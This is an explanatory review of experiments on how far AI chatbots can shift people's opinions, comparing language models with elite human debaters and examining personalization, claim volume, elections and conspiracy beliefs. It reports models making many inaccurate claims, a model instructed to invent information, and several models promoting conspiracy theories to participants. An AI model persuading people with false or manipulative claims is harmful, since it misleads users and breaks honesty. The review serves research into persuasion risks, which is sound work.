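Dalmiere and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4, given personal information, had 81% higher odds of changing opinions than a human without it. This appears to be a much larger benefit, but the comparison cannot isolate the value of personalization because both the persuader and the information differ.

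Researchers in 2026 collected richer data, though mostly to study outcomes other than political opinion. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. One version of the model remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile of the participant from a questionnaire that typically took 26 minutes, and a third had no personal information. How close people felt to the model and how useful they found it depended more on repeated contact than on personalization. Personalization did change how people shared information and sought advice. A persuader might exploit that over weeks or months, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone changed their mind on a contested issue.

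*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) used a fictional scenario, so its 407 participants had no earlier opinions to defend. Framing the message around a person's interests made it less persuasive, and so did a warm tone, though the two together did better than their separate effects would predict. A limit set by people's prior opinions could not have caused these losses. Other work suggests people can like a personal style without acting on it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), the overall evidence that personalization makes AI more persuasive is mixed. None of this work gives reason to expect a large gain from richer data, but no long-running political test has settled the question.

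### The most persuasive combination

To estimate what all these methods could achieve together, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict opinion change from the language model, its post-training, the prompt and the use of personalization. They then measured the observed opinion change in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. Each prediction came from data that excluded that conversation, because selecting conversations by their own results would have favoured those where opinion changed a lot by chance.

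The average effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. With only 500 conversations, the margin of error on the 15.9 is at least ±1.4 points. Among people who initially disagreed with the model's position, the effect was 26.1 points. The models made 22.5 factual claims per conversation, four times the average, and 30% of these claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall.

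When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to use made-up information, its persuasive effect fell by a statistically insignificant 0.73 points. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was hardly a test of unrestrained deception.

An effect of 15.9 points rules out a limit on human persuadability at the 8 to 10 points that ordinary models had reached by early 2025. In both cases, the participants came from the same pool and discussed the same range of issues. The improvement came from better use of existing models.

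There could still be a limit not far above 16 points. When their prompts asked for facts, GPT-4.5 and the March GPT-4o had almost identical effects, 15.5 and 15.4 points, despite the large difference in their estimated compute. Strong persuaders would have similar effects if people could not be persuaded any further. The best combination was barely higher, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' later experiments on different issues, newer models with a similar prompt averaged 13.9 points.

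The small step from 15.5 to 15.9 doesn't require a limit, however. Half of the fact-prompted conversations already used the reward model, and half used personalization. Extending both to every conversation should add only half of their usual gains:

$$15.45 + \frac{0.80}{2} + \frac{0.43}{2} \approx 16.1 \text{ points},$$

where 15.45 is the average for the two models and 0.80 is the reward model's gain in the third experiment. The observed 15.9 is well within the margin of error of this sum. The methods seem to have added up more or less normally, but the last two had little to add.

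A better test would start with the strongest models and the prompt that asks for facts, then use a reward model to select from much more varied replies. Detecting a one-point gain with 80% probability would take about 4,000 people per group, eight times the number of conversations behind the 15.9-point estimate.

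## Whether the best human persuaders mark the limit

If the best human persuaders already change people's minds as much as is possible, AI can match them but not surpass them. The first comparisons between models and humans seemed to fit this idea.

### Parity in the early studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pools seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared models with human writers or conversation partners. It expresses each difference as Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

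$$g \approx \frac{\text{model's average} - \text{human average}}{\text{standard deviation of individual answers}}.$$

The pooled value was 0.02, with a P value of 0.53. On a 0–100 scale where answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, that would put the models 0.6 points ahead.

However, the results varied considerably between studies. The researchers attribute about 76% of this variation to real differences between comparisons and the rest to chance. If models and humans had reached a shared ceiling, the gap between them should have been close to zero in every study. Instead, the average was near zero because models did better in some studies and worse in others.

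The pooled studies also provide little evidence about the strongest persuaders, human or AI. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used a single message. The newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The outcomes measured ranged from policy opinions to compliance in a quiz. The language model, format and subject together explained 82% of the variation between studies, but a statistical model with three factors can easily fit 12 results that well by chance.

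*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a clear trajectory in which models first caught up with ordinary people and then overtook the best persuaders researchers could find. The order is right, but the models, the format and the human opponents all changed between the early and later studies, so their results can't show how fast models improved.

### Laypeople, tournament winners, canvassers and debaters

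In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that AI could exceed even elite human persuaders, because it can produce large amounts of information almost instantly during a conversation. They tested this in their 2026 experiments by comparing AI with five groups of human persuaders.

A web application randomly matched each participant with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, in the control group, a neutral chatbot. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

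The researchers tried hard to find good human persuaders and motivate them to win. They began with 132 laypeople from Prolific, an online recruitment platform. To find a stronger group, they ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations over three weeks, and they invited roughly the top tenth to compete against AI. They also hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm. These canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

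The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted for the ten policy positions that every other group had to argue, and the researchers paid the debaters for about eight hours of research beforehand. All groups except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
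|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first four leads are the gaps between each group and AI's average of about 13 points across three experiments. The last is the gap between the coached debaters and AI in the same experiment. AI averaged 13.9 points in the first two experiments alone.

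In two four-hour coaching sessions, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

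Skill mattered, since the coached debaters had twice the effect of random laypeople. But all of them were strangers to their audience and had to type. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, as might someone the audience already trusts. AI also raised more money for charity than the canvassers did, though a donation is a different outcome from a change of opinion.

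### How much individual persuaders differ

A group's average could hide a few exceptional individuals, so the researchers estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because 43 debaters competed both before and after coaching. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for AI.

These estimates say less about rare talent than the numbers suggest. A coached debater held about 25 conversations on average, and a random layperson only about eight, so luck could make anyone look brilliant or hopeless. To correct for this, the method pulls each person's result towards the average of their group. In a simple version, the weight on a person's own result is

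$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n},$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of true ability within the group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of individual opinions after adjustment for starting opinion, and $n$ is the number of conversations.

Across groups, the researchers estimated $\tau$ at 0.7 points. If $\sigma$ is about 16 points, as in the *Science* study, then the weight for a coached debater is

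$$w = \frac{0.49}{0.49 + 256/25} \approx 0.05.$$

A debater whose true effect was 14 points would therefore typically receive an estimate of about 9.9, because the estimate depends almost entirely on the group's average of 9.7.

When the researchers repeated the analysis without this correction, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI's. They point out that chance would produce about 16, but that figure assumes every human is exactly as persuasive as AI. Most were far less persuasive, so by a rough calculation chance alone should have put fewer than one significantly ahead. The three could still be flukes, since a few extreme conversations can distort a small sample. The experiments show convincingly that elite debaters as a group are less persuasive than AI, but they could have missed an exceptional individual who is at least as persuasive.

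The tournament gives another hint that people may differ by more than 0.7 points. If the spread were only 0.7, perfectly selecting the top tenth would raise the average by about 1.2 points, but the winners beat random laypeople by 2.5. Their practice and better pay may account for the rest.

### Slowing AI down

The AI wrote much faster than the debaters. In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. The platform widened this gap by blocking copying and pasting, so that nobody could use AI-generated text, and by stopping human persuaders from typing while they waited for an answer.

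In the second experiment, the researchers held some of the AI persuaders to human length and speed. A delay of about 92 seconds per message was easy to impose. Length was harder, because models follow a word limit only loosely. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day:

$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\,\bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average message length, $\bar{M}_t$ is the model's average so far, and $p_t$ is the share of the planned conversations already complete. If the aim is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, its next target is $(51 - 0.4 \times 60)/0.6 = 45$ words. In the end, the slowed-down AI averaged 55 words per message, close to the coached debaters' 59.

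When the AI was slowed down, it lost its advantage over the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). In the same experiment, ordinary AI beat the slowed-down version by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5).

Two very different persuaders had the same effect under the same restriction, and one of them did better when the researchers lifted it. The debaters' 9.7 points therefore look more like the limit of what a skilled persuader can achieve in short, slow, typed messages than the limit of how far people can be persuaded.

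Even that claim may be too strong. The models weren't trained to argue 50 words at a time, and a model with that training might have beaten the debaters at their own pace. Human experts might also do better aloud, because the debaters typed only about 34 words a minute and people talk several times faster.

The experiment changed length and delay together, so it can't show which mattered more. People may have learned less from shorter messages, or they may have lost interest during the long waits. Their ratings of their partner somewhat favour the first explanation. Slowing AI down lowered ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned by about 12 points each on a 100-point scale, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7. But people may rate arguments as strong because they have just changed their minds, so the ratings are weak evidence about the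 cause.

### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI's speed helps it persuade because it lets it give more information. They used a language model to extract every fact-checkable claim from the conversations. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at its ordinary speed and about 12 when slowed down.

They then compared 13 sets of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI models. The logarithm of the average claim count accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between the sets ($R^2 = 0.89$), and the fit was just as close for human persuaders alone. This means each doubling of the claim count goes with the same gain in points, so each extra claim goes with a smaller gain than the one before.

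The *Science* study had already found a similar pattern, in which each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). Hackenburg and colleagues obtained this figure by averaging claims and opinions for each of their eight prompts and fitting a line through the averages. They assigned prompts at random, so differences between the participants could not have produced the pattern.

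They also calculated how much of the variation between all their experimental conditions the claim count could explain:

$$\text{share explained} = \frac{R^2_{\text{claims}} - R^2_{\text{baseline}}}{R^2_{\text{best}} - R^2_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The baseline predicts each person's final opinion mainly from their starting opinion. The best available prediction also uses everything known about the condition, including the model, its training and its prompt. The share was 44% across all conditions and 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

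The linear relationship from 2025 does not hold in the newer results. At 0.30 points per claim, going from 12 claims to 37 should have added $25 \times 0.30 = 7.5$ points, but ordinary AI gained only 4.2 over the slowed-down version. Conversations with the newer models also had more claims than the most persuasive conversations in the *Science* study (37 versus 22.5) but a smaller effect (13.9 points versus 15.9). The difference in issues could explain this, but the comparison gives no evidence that the extra claims made the newer models more persuasive.

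### Why more claims may not be what persuades

In both sets of experiments, the researchers randomly assigned things that change the number of claims, such as the prompt or the time limit, but not the number of claims itself. Prompting a model for facts may also make it more confident, specific or relevant, and any of these could make it more persuasive.

The effects of persuasion training suggest that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. In the *Science* study, the reward model raised the Llama models' effect by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. The rest must have come from other improvements in the replies.

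The number of claims alone also doesn't explain how persuasive the coached debaters were. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from roughly 3 claims to 4.6. The slowed-down AI made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. If each doubling of the claim count adds 2.6 points, as the difference between the ordinary and slowed-down AI implies, the slowed-down AI should have been about 3.6 points ahead. The debaters must have chosen better claims or made up the difference in some other way.

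When Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the number of claims, the gap between AI and humans shrank and was no longer significant. When the analysis included the slowed-down AI, humans were an estimated 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same claim count (−0.1 to 3.0). This supports the idea that AI is more persuasive because it makes more claims, and suggests that humans may persuade slightly more with each claim.

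An experiment on conspiracy theories comes closer to varying the amount of information directly. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The participants then discussed it with GPT-4, which tried to change their minds. The researchers gave the model different instructions in different conversations:

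| Version | Participants | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 333 | 1,226 | 26.2 | 10.9 |
| As short as possible | 137 | 588 | 17.7 | 13.8 |
| No facts or reasoned arguments | 129 | – | about 7 | 3.8 |

The figure of about 7 claims is inferred from two numbers that Costello and colleagues report. These conversations contained an average of 0.7 specific empirical claims, which made up 9.9% of all claims.

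The short version, with half the text and a third fewer claims, did slightly better, by an estimated 2.7 points after adjustment (−1.5 to 6.9). If each claim removed had reduced the effect by 0.30 points, the short version would have done about 2.6 points worse, which is outside that range. If each halving of the number of claims had reduced it by 2.6 points, the short version would have done about 1.5 points worse, right at the edge of the range. People may respond differently to facts about conspiracy theories than to facts about policy, so neither rate necessarily applies here. Still, the experiment does not support the view that each extra claim adds persuasion.

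Instructing the model not to use facts and reasoning, by contrast, reduced persuasion by about 7 points. The model used stories, analogies and appeals to empathy instead. The drop shows that evidence and argument matter, but the instruction removed several things at once, including sources, precise details and logical rebuttals. Costello and colleagues suggest that persuasion may depend on finding the right counterevidence rather than on the number of facts.

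In a second experiment, with GPT-5.2, a single message tailored to the participant's theory kept about 79% of the conversation's effect. A few well-chosen arguments can evidently produce much of that effect, at least when the model has an exact account of what someone believes and why.

The expert experiments are also consistent with this account. Hackenburg and colleagues list three ways in which making more claims could persuade people. Each claim might add a little. People might treat a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing.

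These possibilities imply different futures for larger models. Suppose that people change their minds if they meet at least one convincing argument, and that each claim has a 5% chance of being convincing. The chance of success with $n$ claims is

$$1 - 0.95^n,$$

which is 46% for 12 claims, 85% for 37 and 98% for 74. More claims would soon stop helping. A more capable model could still improve by leading with the right argument, but that would mainly save time, since a patient reader would have reached it anyway.

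If people respond only to the number of claims, a better model would be little more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found some signs of this. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number did, with an $R^2$ of 0.75, and people could barely tell when a partner's claims were false. A small model that makes up evidence could then be as persuasive as a large one that gives accurate evidence. In the *Science* study, though, telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

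### What another doubling would cost the reader

People have to read claims to be persuaded by them, however they persuade, and a model can write far more than anyone wants to read. The following calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that the extra claims caused the whole difference between ordinary and slowed-down AI, and that the logarithmic pattern continues.

Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings:

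$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{37}{12}\right) \approx 1.62, \qquad \frac{4.2}{1.62} \approx 2.6 \text{ points per doubling}.$$

An ordinary AI conversation contained about 6.5 replies of 294 words each, or 1,900 words. If people read 240 words a minute, which the experiments didn't measure, reading them takes 8 minutes. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which leaves 6 for thinking and typing.

| Claims | Words to read | Reading time (minutes) | Whole conversation (minutes) | Effect (points) |
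|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1,900 | 8 | 14 | 13.9 |
| 74 | 3,800 | 16 | 22 | 16.5 |
| 148 | 7,600 | 32 | 38 | 19.1 |

The next 2.6 points would take 8 more minutes of reading, and the 2.6 after that would take another 16. These participants were earning about £12 an hour. Few people would read for half an hour about a policy they had not chosen to discuss.

Now suppose that people will read for 8 minutes and no longer. A model that writes ten times as much gains nothing, because they never reach the extra text. It can fit in more claims only by using fewer words for each. Ordinary AI used about 52 words per claim. The slowed-down version, forced to be brief, used about 30 if its conversations had a similar number of turns. At that density, 8 minutes of reading would hold about 64 claims, and the effect would rise by

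$$2.6 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{64}{37}\right) \approx 2 \text{ points},$$

to about 16. Denser text is slower to read, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

Attention would then limit persuasion no matter how much text a model produced. This limit would come from people, but not from stubbornness, since they would still be open to further persuasion and the limit would rise if they gave the conversation more time. A better model could also exceed it by choosing more persuasive arguments, which the calculation leaves out. The results from *Just the Facts* suggest there may be considerable room for this, since its shorter conversations worked at least as well.

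### Whether supplying information takes a large model

AI's speed advantage over humans has little to do with model size. Small models also write much faster than people can read, and they generally need less computing power for each word. If persuasiveness depended only on volume, it would level off as soon as a model could reliably produce relevant claims, and the plateau would not show how far people can be persuaded.

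The clearest evidence on this comes from the two versions of GPT-4o in the *Science* study. The March 2025 version made more than 25 claims per conversation when prompted for facts, and fewer than 10 with other prompts. The same instruction increased the number of claims much less in the August 2024 version. If the two versions are the same size, the difference came from post-training.

Newer models seem to give more information without special encouragement. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.01 claims per message from a newer model, compared with 0.70 across the *Science* study, using the same persuasion prompt and 60 of the same policy positions. The researchers consider the newer model the most obvious explanation, but they did not test the older models alongside it. Even if they are right, the increase could come from post-training as easily as from size.

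A larger model might still know more facts and judge better which ones suit the person it is talking to. Among the models with identical post-training, the larger ones were more accurate, but larger commercial models were not reliably so. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Since accuracy seems to matter little to the immediate persuasive effect, better knowledge may not make a model much more persuasive. Better judgement about which argument to use could matter more, but none of these experiments measured it separately.

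### Combining the skills of many persuaders

People who expect AI to become far more persuasive often point to exceptionally persuasive humans. Some politicians, salespeople and cult leaders have extraordinary influence over certain people, though none can persuade everyone. An AI with all their skills could use whichever suited the listener, and would be more persuasive than any one of these people.

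In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) also distinguishes between typical professionals, the best humans in each field, and persuasion beyond any human. Linch's examples of the best include Henry Kissinger in diplomacy and Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation. Champion debaters are among the world's best at debating, but not necessarily the best at changing a stranger's mind. Beating them therefore doesn't show that AI has surpassed every kind of exceptional persuader, let alone combined their talents.

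The argument is sound as a matter of arithmetic, but the size of the gain depends on how much listeners differ. Imagine two persuaders and an audience with two equally large groups:

| | First group (points) | Second group (points) | Average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader A | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| Persuader B | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| The better one for each listener | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The combination gains 6 points because each persuader persuades some people the other doesn't. If both moved everyone by 10 points, choosing between them for each person would gain nothing.

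The available evidence suggests that listeners differ little in what persuades them. Using personal information about participants made AI only slightly more persuasive in the *Science* study, and Hackenburg and colleagues took this as support for theories that people respond similarly to political messages. Letting the model choose among all the persuasion strategies also worked less well than always telling it to use facts. Either the same approach suits nearly everyone, or models in early 2025 were poor at identifying who needed a different one.

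The expert experiments found no sign that humans persuade some listeners better than AI does. AI was significantly more persuasive in nearly all of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined. Its lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, as one would expect if AI persuades by informing them. But subgroups defined by traits such as age or party may be too broad to reveal the match between individual persuader and listener that the argument relies on.

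The comparison with the slowed-down AI is the best available test of whether current models have already combined the skills of many persuaders. If learning from an enormous amount of human argument had given them a more complete set of skills than any one person has, they should have beaten the debaters even at human speed, but they only matched them. Short typed messages may leave too little room for such skills to show. To find out whether combining skills would make a persuader more effective, researchers could have each listener talk with several exceptional persuaders about comparable issues, then check whether the most effective persuader differs consistently from one listener to the next.

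## How topics, prior opinions and the measuring scale limit the shift

Even if the same arguments work on nearly everyone, they don't shift everyone's opinion by the same amount. Someone who already agrees has little room to move further, and a voter is probably harder to sway about Donald Trump after following him for ten years than about a ballot measure they have just heard of. If prior opinions and topics limit the shift, a more capable model might gain little on some questions and a lot on others.

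### Room to move

A person's room to move is the distance from their starting opinion to the end of the scale. If average agreement starts at 50, AI's effect of 13.9 points in the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders would use

$$\frac{13.9}{100 - 50} \approx 28\%$$

of the room. If average agreement started at 70, the same effect would use 46%.

The top of the scale starts to limit the average shift well before the average reaches 100, because some people reach the top sooner than others. Suppose a persuader would move everyone by the same amount on an endless scale, and two audiences both start at an average of 50. In the spread-out audience, equal numbers of people start at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In the divided audience, half start at 5 and half at 95.

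| Shift on an endless scale (points) | Measured effect, spread-out audience | Measured effect, divided audience |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14 | 10 |
| 30 | 26 | 17.5 |
| 60 | 42 | 32.5 |

For a 15-point shift in opinion, the end of the scale reduces the measured shift by 1 point in the spread-out audience and by a third in the divided one. The measured shift still rises with the persuader's ability in both audiences, so the end of the scale produces diminishing returns but can't explain why an effect would stall at 6 or 8 points.

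Researchers can leave opinions more room to move by choosing issues on which the public is not already near one end of the scale. Hackenburg and colleagues did this when they tested the effect of model size in conversation. They screened the other 697 issues in the *Science* study for relevance and clear wording, but not for moderate support. Their largest overall effect, 15.9 points, comes from those 697 issues, so the limits of the scale may have reduced it slightly.

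A moderate average does not guarantee that each reader has room to shift, since the divided audience in the example also averages 50. In the single-message experiment, the average opinion in each party was moderate, which rules out a simple split between Democrats and Republicans, but people could still have been divided within each party. Hackenburg and colleagues asked for opinions only after people had read the message, so they could not measure how much room each reader had.

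### Adjusting for people who already agree

Economists have a standard way to allow for people who need no persuading. In a review of field evidence on consumers, voters, donors and investors, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, report results as a persuasion rate wherever they can. It applies to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone votes:

$$f = 100 \times \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

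Here $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares of the treatment and control groups that take the action, $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares that receive the message, and $y_0$ is the share that would act without any message.

In one of their examples, a campaign mails out reminders to vote, and turnout in the treatment group is 1 percentage point higher than in the control group. Only 10% of the treatment group received the mailer, so its effect on those people was 10 points. If 80% of them would have voted anyway, only 20% were left to persuade, and the mailer persuaded half of them:

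$$f = 100 \times \frac{0.01}{0.10} \times \frac{1}{1 - 0.80} = 50\%.$$

*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* criticises this measure because it often overstates the share of people whom a message causes to act. The formula is correct if everyone in the treatment group gets the message, nobody in the control group does, and the message dissuades nobody from acting. Chat experiments nearly meet the first two conditions.

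The effects of general-election campaigns remain small even after excluding voters who already agree. If half of all voters already support a candidate, excluding them only doubles the effect. Kalla and Broockman's best guess of 1 voter won over in 800 becomes 1 in 400 among the voters who had room to move.

### People who start out opposed

Opponents of a position have the most room to move toward it on the scale, and in the conversation experiments they moved furthest. The preprint of the *Science* study reports the effect on opponents across all conditions and in the 500 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues predicted would be most persuasive. In those 500 conversations, the effect on opponents was 26.5 points in the preprint and 26.1 in the published article.

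| | All participants (points) | Initial opponents (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average condition | 9.4 | 15.2 |
| Most persuasive conditions | 15.9 | 26.5 |
| Difference | 6.5 | 11.3 |
| Ratio | 1.69 | 1.74 |

Better methods increased the effect by a similar proportion in both columns. If they had instead added the same 6.5 points for everyone, opponents would have moved by 21.7 points, almost 5 fewer than they did. Chance probably doesn't explain that gap. If 200 of the 500 people were opponents, the margin of error on their effect would be a little over ±2 points.

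The two ratios are bound to be somewhat similar because the "all participants" column includes the opponents. If opponents made up 40% of participants, everyone else would have gone from about 5.5 points to 8.8, a ratio of 1.6, which is still close to the ratio for opponents.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, 48% of the people who initially opposed the AI's position supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. A person can change sides by moving only slightly, such as from 45 to 55, so the 48% figure does not mean that half of all firm opponents gave up their views.

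Some people near the middle would also have crossed over without any persuasion, simply because answers vary from one moment to the next. If a share $c$ of opponents would have done so, AI's persuasion rate is

$$f = 100 \times \frac{0.48 - c}{1 - c}.$$

Even the weakest human persuaders had a positive effect on average, so $c$ was presumably below 24%. That puts AI's persuasion rate among opponents between 32% and 48%.

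AI's lead over humans also depended on how much people agreed at the start. It was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for those at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people who already agreed may have had less room to change. This could explain the entire difference if AI's lead was always the same fraction of the remaining room. For example, if the scores at those percentiles were 30 and 70 on a 100-point scale, people would have had 70 and 30 points of room. The ratio between these is 2.3, almost the same as the ratio of 8.7 to 3.7. The actual scores may have been different, however.

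In these results, supporters and opponents both moved towards the persuader, which fits Coppock's claim that the two groups move in parallel. They moved by different amounts, which seems to conflict with that claim. But the scale would make the amounts differ even if an argument had equal force for everyone, because someone who starts at 90 cannot rise by 26 points.

### What people already know

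Knowledge of the issue had a smaller influence. AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little and 5.4 among those who knew more. Of the 14 characteristics that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, only starting opinion and knowledge reliably changed the lead.

Well-informed people may have already heard more of the information AI gives them, or they may be better at rejecting arguments, as in Zaller's model. Either way, part of the limit would lie in the audience. But the figures measure AI's advantage over human persuaders, not its total effect, so the advantage could also have shrunk because human persuaders did better with well-informed people. It also shrank by less than a quarter, which is far short of the point where knowledge makes people impossible to persuade.

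### Candidates and elections

Political scientists have found presidential preferences especially hard to change, which makes them a good test of how much the topic matters. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports four experiments in which participants talked with a chatbot for three to five rounds about one of four votes: the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland.

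In the American presidential experiment, 2,306 participants gave their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, then talked with a chatbot that argued for one of them. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the researchers told the model to be respectful and factual and to acknowledge the person's views. People who already favoured the chatbot's candidate became slightly more favourable, and those who opposed the candidate shifted more in the candidate's favour.

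The shifts were much larger outside the United States. The average changes in the table come from the website Brewminate, and the share of opponents who switched comes from Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*.

| Conversation | Average shift (points) | Opponents who switched |
|---|---|---|
| US, for Harris | Almost 4 (Trump supporters) | 1 in 21 |
| US, for Trump | Over 2 (Harris supporters) | 1 in 35 |
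| Canada and Poland | About 10 | About 1 in 10 |

David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American effect was "a couple of percentage points" overall, still much more than one would expect from campaign advertisements. The average presidential advertisement of 2020 moved preferences by 0.85 points in the archive that Hewitt and colleagues analysed. The comparison is rough because a conversation takes longer than an advertisement and the experiments used different questions. But it suggests that advertisements had not reached the limit of persuasion even on this resistant topic.

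The largest shift was among the roughly 500 people who discussed the Massachusetts ballot measure. A ballot measure has no party label, so this result fits Kalla and Broockman's explanation of why campaigns struggle in general elections. The results from Canada and Poland fit less well, because voters there had party labels too. Perhaps those voters felt less attached to their parties or knew less about the candidates, but these experiments varied neither factor.

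Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the effects may differ in a real campaign. That caveat applies in all three countries and doesn't explain the difference between them.

### Conspiracy theories

Chatbots have shifted beliefs about conspiracies more than presidential preferences, even though conspiracy beliefs also seem resistant to change. In a 2024 experiment, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that talking with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice by about 20%.

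Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether chatbots could also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each participant named a theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model that argued for or against it. In the first experiment, belief started at about 55 out of 100, so it could rise or fall substantially.

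| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The three newer models all moved people further than the standard GPT-4o did, in both directions. If belief again started at about 55, Claude Opus 4.6 raised it around half of the way to the top of the scale. People like those who had talked with GPT-4o could evidently move further. The comparison isn't exact, because the newer models talked with a different sample of people, who also wrote a social media post before and after the conversation. The developers have not published the models' sizes, so the gain could come from post-training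 rather than size. A fourth new model, GPT-5.2, usually refused to promote the theories and argued against them instead.

Some people's ratings also changed far more than the average. When the version of GPT-4o without safeguards argued against a theory, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more. One participant in another experiment went from 49 to 99 on the theory that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Because the scale ends at 100, no persuader could have raised that rating by more than another point. A second conversation corrected the false claims, and the rating fell to 10.

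Beliefs shifted more for some conspiracy theories, and in some people, than in others. Costello and colleagues estimated the gap in belief between people who heard the case for a theory and people who heard the case against it. The gap was 38.7 points for the claim that the US government was behind the September 11 attacks and 18.3 points for the claim of a cover-up at Area 51, an American military base. The average gap was 17.5 points in the quarter of participants who were hardest to persuade and 39.1 points in the quarter who were easiest. People who trusted AI shifted more and frequent AI users shifted less, but political identification made no reliable difference.

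A shortage of true arguments can also limit persuasion. When researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but remained about as good at debunking them. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and often argued against the theory instead. When it did promote the theory, its effect was only 64% of the usual size. A more capable model could choose its facts more cleverly, but it could not find sound evidence for a conspiracy that never happened.

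Evidence can also be scarce because an event is recent. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with people who suspected a conspiracy, within days of the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk. Conversations reduced belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. In *Just the Facts*, where participants chose any theory they believed, belief fell by 10.9 points.

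The two events give only weak support to the idea that a shortage of facts explains the smaller effects. Investigators had released rather more about Kirk's killer than about the man who shot at Trump, about whom almost nothing was public, yet the effects were nearly the same. The model also adapted in the Trump conversations by relying less on evidence and more on pointing out how little anyone knew. It did 5.6 points better than a written list of the available facts, so the facts alone did not account for its effect.

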